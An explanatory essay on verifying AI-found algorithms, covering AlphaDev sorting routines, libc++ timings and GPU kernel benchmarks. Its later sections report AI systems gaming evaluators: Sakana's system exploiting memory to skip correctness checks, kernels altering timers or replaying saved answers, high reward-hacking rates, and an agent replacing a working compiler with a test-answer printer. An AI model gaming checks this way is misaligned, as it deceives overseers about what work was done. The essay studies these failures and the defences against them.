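Exact arithmetic can also check a continuous range. The polynomial P above is positive at all 101 test points. Its Sturm chain consists of P, its derivative 2(x − 0.505), and the constant 10⁻⁶, which is the negative of the remainder from dividing P by its derivative. Their signs are +, −, + at x = 0, with two changes, and +, +, + at x = 1, with none. By Sturm's theorem, the difference between these counts is the number of distinct roots between 0 and 1, so P crosses zero twice in that interval.

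Roeling used Sturm chains for a problem about how early a function and its Fourier transform can both stop changing sign. He took a polynomial found numerically, rounded the points where it touches zero without crossing to fractions, and built an exact polynomial from them. He then proved that the exact polynomial stays non-negative from a certain point to infinity. The numerical search had suggested a bound of about 0.572588699, and the proof gives 0.572588700. The earlier published bound was 0.572990.

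Georgiev and colleagues worked on the same problem and reported the square of this bound. They tried a fast evaluator that they call leaky and a slower one based on fractions, but don't say which one produced each result in their table. As the number of adjustable double roots rises from seven to ten, their bound improves by less than 0.0001 per step, to 0.32784. With eleven, it drops by 0.0036. The drop may well be real, since other mathematicians have announced an unpublished bound of 0.3102, but it could also mean that the evaluator missed a late sign change. The table gives the roots, so a Sturm chain could settle the question.

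### Testing the checker

*The Endless Exam*, a benchmark of 69 construction problems, uses a second verifier with separately written mathematical checks to retest every construction that the first accepts. The two verifiers agreed on all of these constructions, rejected every deliberately invalid test case, and matched exhaustive checks on small instances of two problems. Because the second verifier tests only accepted constructions, it can catch false acceptances, which matter more for record claims, but not false rejections.

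Deliberately invalid test cases are most useful when they are nearly valid, because an optimiser ends up near the boundary of what the evaluator accepts. One good test is to repeat a vector in a valid kissing configuration. A carelessly written evaluator might avoid comparing a vector with itself by skipping all pairs of equal vectors. It would then accept any number of copies of the same sphere.

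A benchmark can also use an answer format that avoids rounding. One of the benchmark's tasks is to place 46 points in a square so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The coordinates must be whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, so the verifier can calculate all 15,180 triangle areas exactly, but the grid may exclude a slightly better arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a similar limitation when they studied how often points can lie on lines. They allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, although some arrangements of points and lines cannot occur on such a grid.

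Repeating a numerical check on a finer grid can fail to expose an error. Roeling was also trying to raise a constant that controls how closely prime numbers cluster. If it exceeds 8, there are infinitely many groups of three primes within a fixed distance of each other. An early run with a size parameter near 3,600 gave a value above 8 that was stable on finer grids and below the known theoretical limit. But the result did not hold up when Roeling reconstructed the candidate independently. The trial function had collapsed into a narrow peak, and inconsistent numerical integration had inflated its score. He later used a different method to certify a value just above 8 with a size parameter of 3,655.

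Two independent verifiers would both be wrong if the people who wrote them misread the problem in the same way, just as several proof checkers would all accept a misstated theorem. Running the optimiser on a problem with a known answer can reveal such a mistake, as it did with the triangle densities. But the supposedly known answer can also be wrong. In a problem about the zeros of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results did not match the region that Georgiev and colleagues expected. The evaluator was correct, but the researchers had overlooked a consequence of their condition that the zeros sum to zero. They used AlphaEvolve's examples to conjecture two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

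## Instruction counts, correctness tests and running time: sorting routines

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system from 2023, searched for short sorting routines. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) claimed that the routines sort correctly, that some have fewer instructions than the best human versions, and that they run faster. The first two claims can be checked exactly. For example, thirteen tests are enough to check a simple routine that sorts exactly three numbers, even though it has to work for any three. Whether the routines run faster depends on the processor, the data and the code they replaced.

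AlphaDev treats programming as a game in which each move adds one machine instruction, and it receives a reward for correct outputs and short running times. It does not use a language model. DeepMind translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++ and contributed them to libc++, the LLVM project's version of the C++ standard library, where routines that sort longer lists call them repeatedly.

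### Thirteen tests for three numbers

AlphaDev's fixed-size routines use only three kinds of instruction, which copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a particular result. The routines are branchless, meaning they contain no jumps, so they run the same instructions in the same order on every input.

One test per ordering is enough to check that the routine sorts correctly. For example, (7, 2, 5) and (90, −4, 31) have the same ordering. At the start, each of the processor's registers (its storage slots) holds a value from the same position in both inputs. A plain copy keeps it that way. A comparison has the same outcome for both inputs, so a conditional copy also does the same thing to both. The routine therefore rearranges the two inputs identically, and if it sorts one, it sorts the other.

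Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties. In six of them, all the numbers differ. In another six, exactly two are equal, since there are three possible pairs and each can be smaller or larger than the remaining number. In the last one, all three are equal.

| Numbers to sort | Orderings without ties | Orderings including ties | Inputs of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
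| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, argue that testing the orderings without ties is enough for their programs, which copy conditionally only after "less than" or "greater than". Their argument needs a further condition, as a routine for two numbers x and y shows. The routine has a spare register s, which starts at 0.

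1. Compare x with y.
2. If x < y, copy x to s.
3. If x > y, copy y to s.
4. If x > y, copy x to y.
5. Copy s to x.

The routine sorts (3, 5) and (5, 3) correctly, but it turns (4, 4) into (0, 4), because neither condition holds and s is still 0. AlphaDev's tests included ties, so they would have caught this.

Testing a program only on 0s and 1s can also miss errors. This shortcut works for classical sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, but AlphaDev's programs compare and copy values in separate instructions. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 inputs of four 0s and 1s but turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 3, 4). For six to eight numbers, they restricted which values a conditional copy could involve and proved that the shortcut is then valid.

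A routine's comparisons must also match the intended order. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a 15-instruction routine for sorting three signed integers. The routine reads its comparison results from the processor's carry flag, which treats numbers as unsigned, so −1 counts as 4,294,967,295. It therefore turns (−1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, −1), although it would pass all 13 tests on small positive numbers.

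The argument does not extend to programs that do arithmetic on their inputs. AlphaDev also produced a decoder for VarInt, Google's compact format for storing integers, and DeepMind tested it on 80 inputs that cover common cases. Each input is five bytes long, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Testing every candidate in a search on all of them would take too long, but testing only the final program would take about 18 minutes at a billion tests per second.

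### One instruction fewer

The best human routine for three numbers had 18 instructions and AlphaDev's has 17. Anyone can count them. Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, marks the line that AlphaDev removed. With inputs a, b and c in registers, the old routine worked like this:

1. Put the smaller of b and c in *lo* and the larger in *hi*.
2. Put the smaller of a and *hi* in *m*. The larger is the largest of all three numbers.
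3. Copy *m* into the register for the smallest number.
4. If *m* ≥ *lo*, put *lo* in that register. Otherwise, put *lo* in the register for the middle number, which until then holds *m*.

AlphaDev's routine leaves out step 3, a copy that never affects the result. The register for the smallest number still holds a, which the routine loaded there at the start. If *m* is less than *lo*, then *m* cannot be *hi*, so it must be a, and step 3 replaces a with itself. If *m* is at least *lo*, step 4 overwrites the register.

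Mankowitz and colleagues also claim to have proved by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. This is false as stated. Neri published a 14-instruction program that sorts signed integers using a loop, and a 15-instruction program that sorts unsigned ones using a small lookup table. The claim can only be about the instructions that AlphaDev could use. With those, Ullrich and Hack also found a minimum of 17 instructions, made up of 11 for the sorting itself, three to load the numbers from memory and three to store them. For four numbers, they proved a minimum of 20 before loads and stores by ruling out every program of length 19. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, the length of both AlphaDev's routine and the human one.

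### Why 70% shrinks to 1.7%

In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) announced improvements to libc++ of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. The supplement to the paper has the underlying times. These are for 32-bit unsigned integers on an Intel Skylake processor:

| Elements | Old libc++ | With AlphaDev's routines | Change | Saving |
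|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.79 ns | 1.98 ns | −71% | 4.8 ns |
| 16 | 10.5 ns | 9.5 ns | −9.1% | 1.0 ns |
| 1,024 | 32.8 ns | 31.9 ns | −2.8% | 0.9 ns |
| 262,144 | 61.4 ns | 60.8 ns | −1.0% | 0.6 ns |

The times must be per element, since no processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. From 16 elements upwards, the saving is about one nanosecond per element or less, while the total time per element keeps growing. A large sort repeatedly splits the array into smaller pieces, and each doubling of the array adds roughly one more round of splitting, which the new routines do not speed up. In Tunney's simplified version of the library's method, the new routines sort only pieces of two to five elements, and a different method sorts pieces of 6 to 32.

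DeepMind compared running times on three processors, with three data types on each. Sorting five elements took 59% to 79% less time across the nine combinations. For 262,144 elements, the results ranged from 2.8% less time to 1.2% more, and one showed no significant difference. The announced 1.7% reduction matches the result at this size for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor, the second best of the nine. On the Skylake processor, sorting decimal numbers became slower at 16 elements and at most of the larger sizes.

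A small p-value does not establish what caused a 1% or 2% change in running time. Sorting a single element involves no work, so it serves as a control, but with the new routines this case appeared 7% faster on Skylake and 4% slower on the ARM processor, both with p-values that round to 0.000. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute such slowdowns to noise in a very short measurement. The p-value shows that the running times of the two compiled programs differed consistently, which can happen for reasons such as where the code is placed in memory.

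The 70% is far too large for that kind of effect, but little of it can come from the instruction that AlphaDev saved. The new code also removed the branches in the old libc++ code, and Mankowitz and colleagues credit both changes. On ARM processors, this kind of routine needs no temporary copies, as Tunney points out, yet the time for five elements fell by about 60%. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already reported significant speed-ups from using branchless code for the small pieces in quicksort, although counting comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage. Most of the 70% therefore probably comes from branchless code, a known technique that libc++ had not yet adopted.

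### How AlphaDev timed its candidates

The libc++ figures come from a standard benchmark that DeepMind ran after the search. For routines that accept a varying number of elements, AlphaDev also used running time during the search. Each timing was the fifth percentile of 1,000 measurements, the value that only 5% of them fall below. Each measurement ran the routine on 10,000 random inputs. Mankowitz and colleagues chose the fifth percentile because most disturbances, such as another program interrupting, can only slow a routine down. But it also leaves out some delays that real programs experience, such as waiting for data from memory.

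Selection bias should be small here. AlphaDev mostly relied on a neural network's prediction of running time. It explored at most 12 million programs and timed fewer than 0.002% of them, or about 240 at most. DeepMind then measured the winners again on 100 machines instead of the ten used in training. The routine for up to five numbers took about 31 clock cycles per input, 5.8% fewer than the human version's 33. The 95% confidence interval is only about 0.2% either way, but it doesn't cover other processors or kinds of data.

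### When a shorter program is a faster one

For the fixed-size routines, AlphaDev used the number of instructions as a proxy for running time. To test this proxy, Mankowitz and colleagues generated correct programs of different lengths with a variant of AlphaDev based on random edits, and timed them all.

| Routine | Correlation between length and time |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3 or exactly 4 numbers | 1.00 |
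| Exactly 5 | 0.98 |
| Exactly 6 | 0.99 |
| Exactly 7 | 0.98 |
| Up to 3 | 0.65 |
| Up to 4 | −0.02 |
| Up to 5 | −0.68 |

The first four rows cover branchless programs, in which every instruction runs every time. The last three rows cover programs with branches, and for up to five numbers the longer programs tended to be faster.

A branch lets a program skip or repeat instructions, so the length of the listing can differ from the number of instructions that run. Neri's 14-instruction program runs 10 instructions if the largest number is already last and 20 if it isn't. The human routine for up to four numbers is long because it contains a separate sorting network for each possible length, but each input uses only one of them. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers and then inserts the fourth. Sharing code in this way shortens the listing but doesn't necessarily reduce the number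 of instructions that run for a given input.

Branches also require the processor to predict which instructions come next, because it starts on them before the comparison is finished. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work. With random inputs to Neri's 14-instruction program, the largest of the three numbers is last a third of the time, so even the best fixed prediction is wrong a third of the time. If a wrong prediction delays the program by 15 clock cycles, that adds five cycles on average. AlphaDev's branchless routine took only about nine cycles in total on one of Neri's machines. On nearly sorted data, the processor would usually predict correctly and the branch would add very little time.

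Even without branches, instruction count correlates with running time only among similar programs. A processor can run several instructions at once if none depends on another's result, and some instructions take much less time than others. Ullrich and Hack explain that a modern processor can carry out a copy between registers just by relabelling them, though the instruction still takes up space and decoding time. AlphaDev removed this kind of instruction. For sorting three numbers, Ullrich and Hack listed all the shortest correct programs and then had to time them to find the fastest, since they all had the same number of instructions.

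DeepMind chose faster code over shorter code when the two conflicted. AlphaDev's shortest routine for sorting five numbers has 42 instructions, but DeepMind based the libc++ version on one with 43 because the longer one led to more efficient C++. On a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, but AlphaDev's took 12% less time because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

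### Measurements by other people

| Routine | Processor | Data | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neri's 18-instruction routine for three numbers | AMD Ryzen 7 1800X, Intel i7-10510U | 32-bit integers | AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine | 1.07 to 1.29 times as fast |
| Mimicry's 9-instruction routine for three numbers | Intel Sandy Bridge and Coffee Lake, AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integers | AlphaDev's routine | 13% to 41% less time |
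| The same routine | AMD Zen+ | 32-bit integers | AlphaDev's routine | 9% slower |
| Tunney's quicksort with the small routines | Intel Core i9-12900KS | 64-bit integers | The same quicksort without them | 255 MB/s, compared with 275 MB/s |

Neri's faster routine is ordinary C++, and he does not claim to have invented it. He drew 32,768 test cases evenly from the 13 orderings and subtracted the benchmark's own running time. On the Ryzen, the same source code took 22% less time when compiled with gcc than with clang.

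The second and third rows come from mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a report by the developer of a rival search tool. Its 9-instruction routine for three numbers uses SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Loading and storing three numbers with these instructions is awkward, and particularly slow on Zen+, so mimicry's 12-instruction routine for four numbers is faster on all four processors.

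Tunney found that a whole sort ran 7% faster without the small routines. This does not refute DeepMind's figures, because Tunney used a self-written quicksort instead of libc++ and doesn't give the array length or the number of runs. In contrast, *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reports a gain with AlphaDev's routines for three to five numbers. A quicksort using them was 1.5 times as fast as classical quicksort on sorted arrays of 10,000 elements, but classical quicksort is a much easier baseline to beat than an optimised library.

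Libraries built around SIMD instructions have sped up large sorts far more than AlphaDev did. On Tunney's computer, Google's vqsort reached 1,155 MB/s, more than four times the speed of either quicksort. The documentation of djbsort (2026), another such library, compares five such libraries with the standard C++ sort on AMD Zen 3 and Intel Skylake processors, and shows the standard sort among the slower options. The SIMD advantage is larger for 32-bit integers than for 64-bit ones because one instruction can process twice as many of them.

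Whether a user sees something like the 70% or the 1.7% depends on the lengths of the arrays their programs sort. The djbsort documentation cites a measurement by Lukas Bergdoll, who found that when he compiled 60 Rust packages, about half of the sorting time was spent on arrays of at most 20 elements.

### The routines in libc++ since 2022

The branchless small sorts were still in libc++ in January 2025, but the code around them had changed several times. Nilay Vaish's *Modify std::sort* (2022) replaced the method for splitting arrays of numbers and reported up to 50% better performance. If the splitting takes less time, the same saving from the small routines becomes a larger share of the total running time, so DeepMind's 1.7% applies to an earlier version of the library.

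Vaish's change could also make the sort read past the end of the array when a programmer supplied an inconsistent comparison function, such as one that puts a before b and also b before a. According to LLVM's change log, the maintainers withdrew the change from version 16 for this reason. Vaish (2023) expected it to return in version 17 after others had added safeguards. Testing all 13 orderings would not have exposed the problem, because all of them are consistent.

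In August 2024 a maintainer simplified the code that chooses between the branchless and ordinary small sorts. Another maintainer reverted the change in September because of a slowdown. The change was restored at the end of October, with the explanation that it slowed down small inputs but also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones.

### AlphaTensor's schemes for particular chips

Operation counts do not fully determine running time in matrix multiplication either. DeepMind mainly used AlphaTensor to reduce the number of multiplications, but in 2022 it also had the system search for schemes that ran quickly on two chips, Nvidia's V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2 AI chip. It reported that the resulting schemes multiplied large matrices 10% to 20% faster than commonly used methods on the same hardware. They needed as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions,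 but ran faster because the compiler could combine the additions efficiently.

Those additions can take more time than their operation count suggests. Splitting an 8,192×8,192 matrix into a 4×4 grid gives blocks with 2,048 rows and columns. Multiplying two blocks takes about 17 billion operations and adding them takes about 4 million, a ratio of roughly 4,000 to one. But an addition has to read two blocks from memory and write one back, just as a multiplication does, so a chip can spend much of its time on additions moving data. How much time depends on the chip's memory and compiler, and the schemes that DeepMind tuned for one of its two chips did less well on the other.

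## Timing on hardware: GPU and TPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a GPU or a Google TPU. Large AI models spend most of their running time in kernels, so even a modest speed-up can save a lot of money. The speed-ups claimed for AI-written kernels in published work range from a few per cent to more than a hundredfold, and several of the largest turned out to be measurement errors.

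### How to time a kernel

The CPU puts a kernel in a queue and moves on before the GPU has finished running it. A fair timing therefore needs synchronisation, meaning the clock stops only once the GPU is done. If queueing takes 5 microseconds and the calculation takes 1 millisecond, the kernel would look about 200 times as fast as it is without synchronisation.

The first few runs are usually slow, because the software is still compiling code and reserving memory. If the first run takes 20 milliseconds and the next nine take 1 millisecond each, the average is 2.9 milliseconds. Testers therefore discard some warm-up runs. But repeating runs can also make the measured time too short, because data from one run may still be in the chip's cache, a small and very fast memory, when the next run starts.

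*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026), a kernel benchmark from NVIDIA, uses 10 warm-up runs and then 50 timed runs in each of three trials. It overwrites the cache before every timed run and locks the chip's clock frequency. Clearing the cache makes the timings comparable but not necessarily realistic, because in a working model a kernel often starts right after the one that produced its input, when part of that input is still in the cache.

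Speed also depends on the shape of the input, so a kernel that is fast on one shape can be slow on another. Programmers split large matrices into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory. With tiles of 128 rows, a matrix of 4,096 rows needs exactly 32 tiles, but one of 4,100 rows needs 33, and the last tile holds only four rows.

The evaluator also has to check that the kernel's answers are correct to within a tolerance, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. A loose tolerance lets a candidate save time by calculating with fewer digits. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a stricter version of one common test. It lowers the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and raises the number of warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and of timed runs from 10 to 128. If the timing errors are independent, the extra timed runs make the average about 3.6 times as precise. Greater precision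 also reduces the selection bias that comes from reporting the fastest correct candidate for each task, as *CudaForge* (2025) does.

A speed-up is a ratio, so it can be large because the baseline is slow. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero off its diagonal, only rescales the rows of the other matrix, so each entry of the result needs one multiplication. A baseline that fills in all the zeros and runs an ordinary product of 4,096×4,096 matrices does 4,096 multiplications per entry. A kernel could run 50 times faster than this baseline, but a programmer could get most of that gain by rewriting one line.

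### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It translates operations written in PyTorch, a popular framework for AI models, into CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, and then searches for faster versions. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). One of the largest gains, about 57 times, was on diagonal matrices.

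The accompanying report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave much smaller typical figures. It used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks. Level 1 has single operations, level 2 short sequences of operations, and level 3 whole neural networks. The report's baselines were PyTorch running each task one operation at a time and PyTorch compiling the task first, which lets it merge operations.

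| | Ordinary PyTorch as baseline | Compiled PyTorch as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at least as fast as the baseline | 186 of 250 | 149 of 250 |
| Median speed-up, those tasks only | 1.52× | 2.24× |
| Median speed-up, all tasks | 1.34× | 1.49× |
| Median speed-up, single operations | 1.13× | 2.53× |
| Median speed-up, whole networks | 1.29× | 0.92× |

The 1.52 in the report's summary leaves out the 64 tasks without an improvement. The choice of baseline matters even more. On whole networks, the median kernel was faster than ordinary PyTorch but slower than compiled PyTorch. On single operations, compiling often doesn't help, so comparing against compiled PyTorch made Sakana's kernels look better than they should.

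All these figures predate any testing of the kernels outside Sakana. The company had published more than 17,000 kernels, and outside users soon began running them. These users found that one kernel listed as 150 times faster was three times slower, so the published figure was 450 times too high.

Sakana then admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels with the discovery. The company apologised and said that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Halfacree mentions that Sakana had already thrown out early results in which the system cheated by reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run.

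An evaluator that runs the original operation before the candidate can wrongly pass a candidate that computes nothing. The original's correct output can remain in the GPU's memory, and the candidate may be given the same memory for its own output. The evaluator then compares the correct answer with itself, passes the candidate, and records an extremely short runtime.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

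### The corrected figures

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and reported an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times, within the range that Ha had predicted.

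Some of the false speed-ups were between 50-fold and 120-fold, and an ordinary average is very sensitive to such values. Across 200 tasks, a single false 120-fold speed-up adds about 0.6 to the average, but it would raise the geometric mean (the 200th root of the product of the speed-ups) by only 2.4%.

The paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting values, and it includes the backward pass, which training needs to adjust a model's parameters. KernelBench tested only the forward pass, at a single configuration. On robust-kbench, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on the forward pass, with smaller gains on the backward pass.

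Before testing kernels on a GPU, the new system has language models check them for errors. These models classified 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error, in sets of only 30 kernels each. The checks are useful for saving GPU time but far too inaccurate to certify a kernel, so the system still runs the kernels that pass.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still uses the original archive for comparison. For each of 59 problems, it starts with the archive's fastest kernel marked correct, reviews it for cheating, and moves to the next-fastest whenever one fails. The comparison is still rough because Sakana's speed-ups are relative to Sakana's own baseline, while the new system's baseline runs on later versions of PyTorch and CUDA.

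### Tasks with a shortcut

Some KernelBench tasks allowed a kernel to be correct and fast without doing the intended work. One type of task applied softmax and then averaged the results. Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so the average of the outputs is always 1/n, and a kernel can output that constant without reading its input. The resulting speed-up is not evidence of skill at writing softmax kernels, though calling this cheating seems a little harsh, since a good compiler might do the same.

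METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dropped 43 KernelBench tasks when it re-examined the benchmark in 2025. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, lists METR's reasons. Some tasks had outputs smaller than the tolerance of about 0.01, so a kernel could pass by returning only zeros. Others had outputs that barely changed when the random inputs did. The lab repaired most of the flawed tasks and replaced the rest, but kept some aggressive simplifications that also occur in real models.

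Many tasks were also too small. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, whatever it calculates. One task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. If 8 of those were starting time, a kernel that did the calculation twice as fast would take 10.5 microseconds and look only 1.24 times as fast. The lab enlarged this task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, and aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds for tasks on the first two levels.

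The update also offers more varied random inputs, though the old ones remain the default. Softmax again shows why the inputs matter, because it takes the exponential of each one, and in a common 16-bit number format the result overflows once an input exceeds about 11. A kernel can avoid this by first subtracting the largest input from all of them, but skipping that step saves some time. Standard normal inputs essentially never reach 11, so a kernel that skips it still passes.

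### What the chip cannot do

A reader can reject some claims without running anything, because a chip can do only so many operations per second and move only so much data. The KernelBench update works through the example of multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100:

- The textbook method takes 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations. The chip's peak is about 990 trillion per second, so the calculation takes at least 0.14 milliseconds.
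- Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.

The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the shortest possible running time is the larger of the two numbers, 0.14 milliseconds. If the existing kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds, no replacement that does the same calculation can be more than about 1.4 times as fast. A claimed speedup of 10 times can therefore be rejected as false without finding the bug behind it.

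The limit assumes a particular method. Using Strassen's scheme once lowers the calculation time to about 0.12 milliseconds, before counting the extra additions. Lin and colleagues' software computes such limits automatically, but only from the shapes of the inputs, so it doesn't account for a matrix that is mostly zeros or an answer that is constant. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

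SOL-ExecBench applies this idea to 235 problems from 124 AI models. Let T be the kernel's running time, T₀ the hardware limit and T₁ the baseline's time. The score is

(T₁ − T₀) / ((T − T₀) + (T₁ − T₀)).

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Lin and colleagues ran their own optimiser on the benchmark, with PyTorch as the baseline, and got a median score of 0.732. By the formula, the median kernel closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit.

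Across all the test cases, a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch was only weakly correlated with its distance from the limit (0.10 on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still more than 10 times slower than the limit. Such large gaps also make the limit less useful for detecting false claims. When the baseline is 100 times slower than the limit, a false claim of a 20-fold speed-up is still within the limit.

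### What the false timings measured

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their optimiser's submissions, or 14.5%. Their categories correspond to different errors of measurement:

| What was wrong with the timing | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel calculated with fewer digits than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| The submission had altered the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
| The work ran in a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
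| The timed runs returned an answer saved from an earlier run | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Lowering precision is the most common category and the closest to legitimate engineering, since many AI models tolerate it. Lin and colleagues allow it if the answers stay within a tight tolerance. For most problems, they set the tolerance by running the original operation repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the observed error. A kernel outside that tolerance may still be useful, but its speed-up is measured against a different calculation.

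In the next three categories, the reported time is not the time the calculation took. Synchronising the whole GPU catches work that the timer missed. New inputs at new memory addresses make a saved answer useless, and the evaluator can confirm that its timer is unchanged. A language model also inspects each submission's code before the code runs, and people review every kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

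The 14.5% counts only what these checks flagged, for one optimiser on one set of problems. Some cheating kernels may have passed, and the language model may have flagged some legitimate ones. Evaluators still needed such protection in November 2026, when *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) described isolating the correct outputs and inspecting code before compiling it. Its prompts also discourage cheating, but the evaluator does not rely on them.

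### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

A kernel can pass all of these checks and still be useless in practice. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, measured how often this happens by giving each optimisation task a public score visible to the optimiser and a private score hidden from it.

For 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the kernel's speed-up when run by itself. For the private score, the researchers put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster, or if the private test failed. They also used ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, computing the public score on some of the test cases and the private score on all of them. Each search ran for 100 steps, with three trials per task.

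| Model | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These are the rates for the plain search. With four variants included, in which the model sometimes reviewed its own work for hacking, the overall rates were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for contest problems. Longer searches made the mismatch worse. The success rate for kernels was 26.4 points higher on the public score than on the private score after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

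Self-review had inconsistent effects. When the model reviewed its work after a random 15% of steps, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but at 10% and 20% of steps the rate was slightly higher than with no review. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value would work, so some of the improvement may be chance. Reviewing every new best result lowered the rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on contest problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

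The 73.8% does not mean that three-quarters of the kernels cheated. Suppose a kernel takes up a fraction f of a model's training time, and a new version is s times as fast. The total time then falls by

f × (1 − 1/s).

If f is 1% and s is 1.5, training takes 0.33% less time. Ordinary variation between runs can easily hide that difference, so a good kernel would be likely to count as a hack. A kernel that is correct on the forward pass but does not support the backward pass would also fail, although KernelBench does not require backward support. The figure is better read as the share of results whose apparent gain disappeared in training. Read that way, it is compatible with the 14.5% in SOL-ExecBench, which measures rule violations.

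The same four researchers, from the company Weco AI, later published *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a separate study that reprints the workshop paper in an appendix. They had AI agents write 30 larger programs, such as databases and compilers, with visible and hidden tests. The agents rarely cheated deliberately. More often, they built each feature separately and the features failed when combined.

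In one of the rare cases, an agent had written a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it cheated by writing a program that recognised the visible test cases and printed stored answers. The search kept this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and discarded the compiler.

Hidden tests can reduce hacking if they decide which changes are kept. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco AI, an optimiser rewrote another optimiser's code and kept a rewrite only if it did better on hidden tests. Although none of those tests involved kernels, hacking fell from 21 of 38 kernel-model combinations (55%) to 12 (32%). With the company's own hand-built optimiser, the figure was 15 (39%). The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly persuasive,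 but the difference of three between the final version and the hand-built one could easily be chance.

### AlphaEvolve's kernels

Google DeepMind's claims for AlphaEvolve are much smaller than Sakana's and better supported. Novikov and colleagues report an average speed-up of 23% for a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve changed only the rule that chooses the tile sizes, so the kernel's answers remain correct by construction. The baseline was a rule that Google's experts had written, which is harder to beat than an unoptimised PyTorch operation.

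DeepMind collected input shapes from the kernel's users, gave half of them to the search, and kept the other half to test the final rule. Selection bias is unlikely to explain much of the 23% gain, because if each timing had an error of 1%, picking the best of a thousand equally good rules would add only about 3% to the measured gain. The average over shapes can still overstate the speedup in practice if the common shapes gained less than the rare ones.

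The paper also says that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Together, the two figures give an estimate of how much of the training time the kernel took up. This is arithmetic and not a figure that Google has published. If a 23% speed-up means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's own time fell by 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7%. Its share was therefore

f = 1% / 18.7% ≈ 5%.

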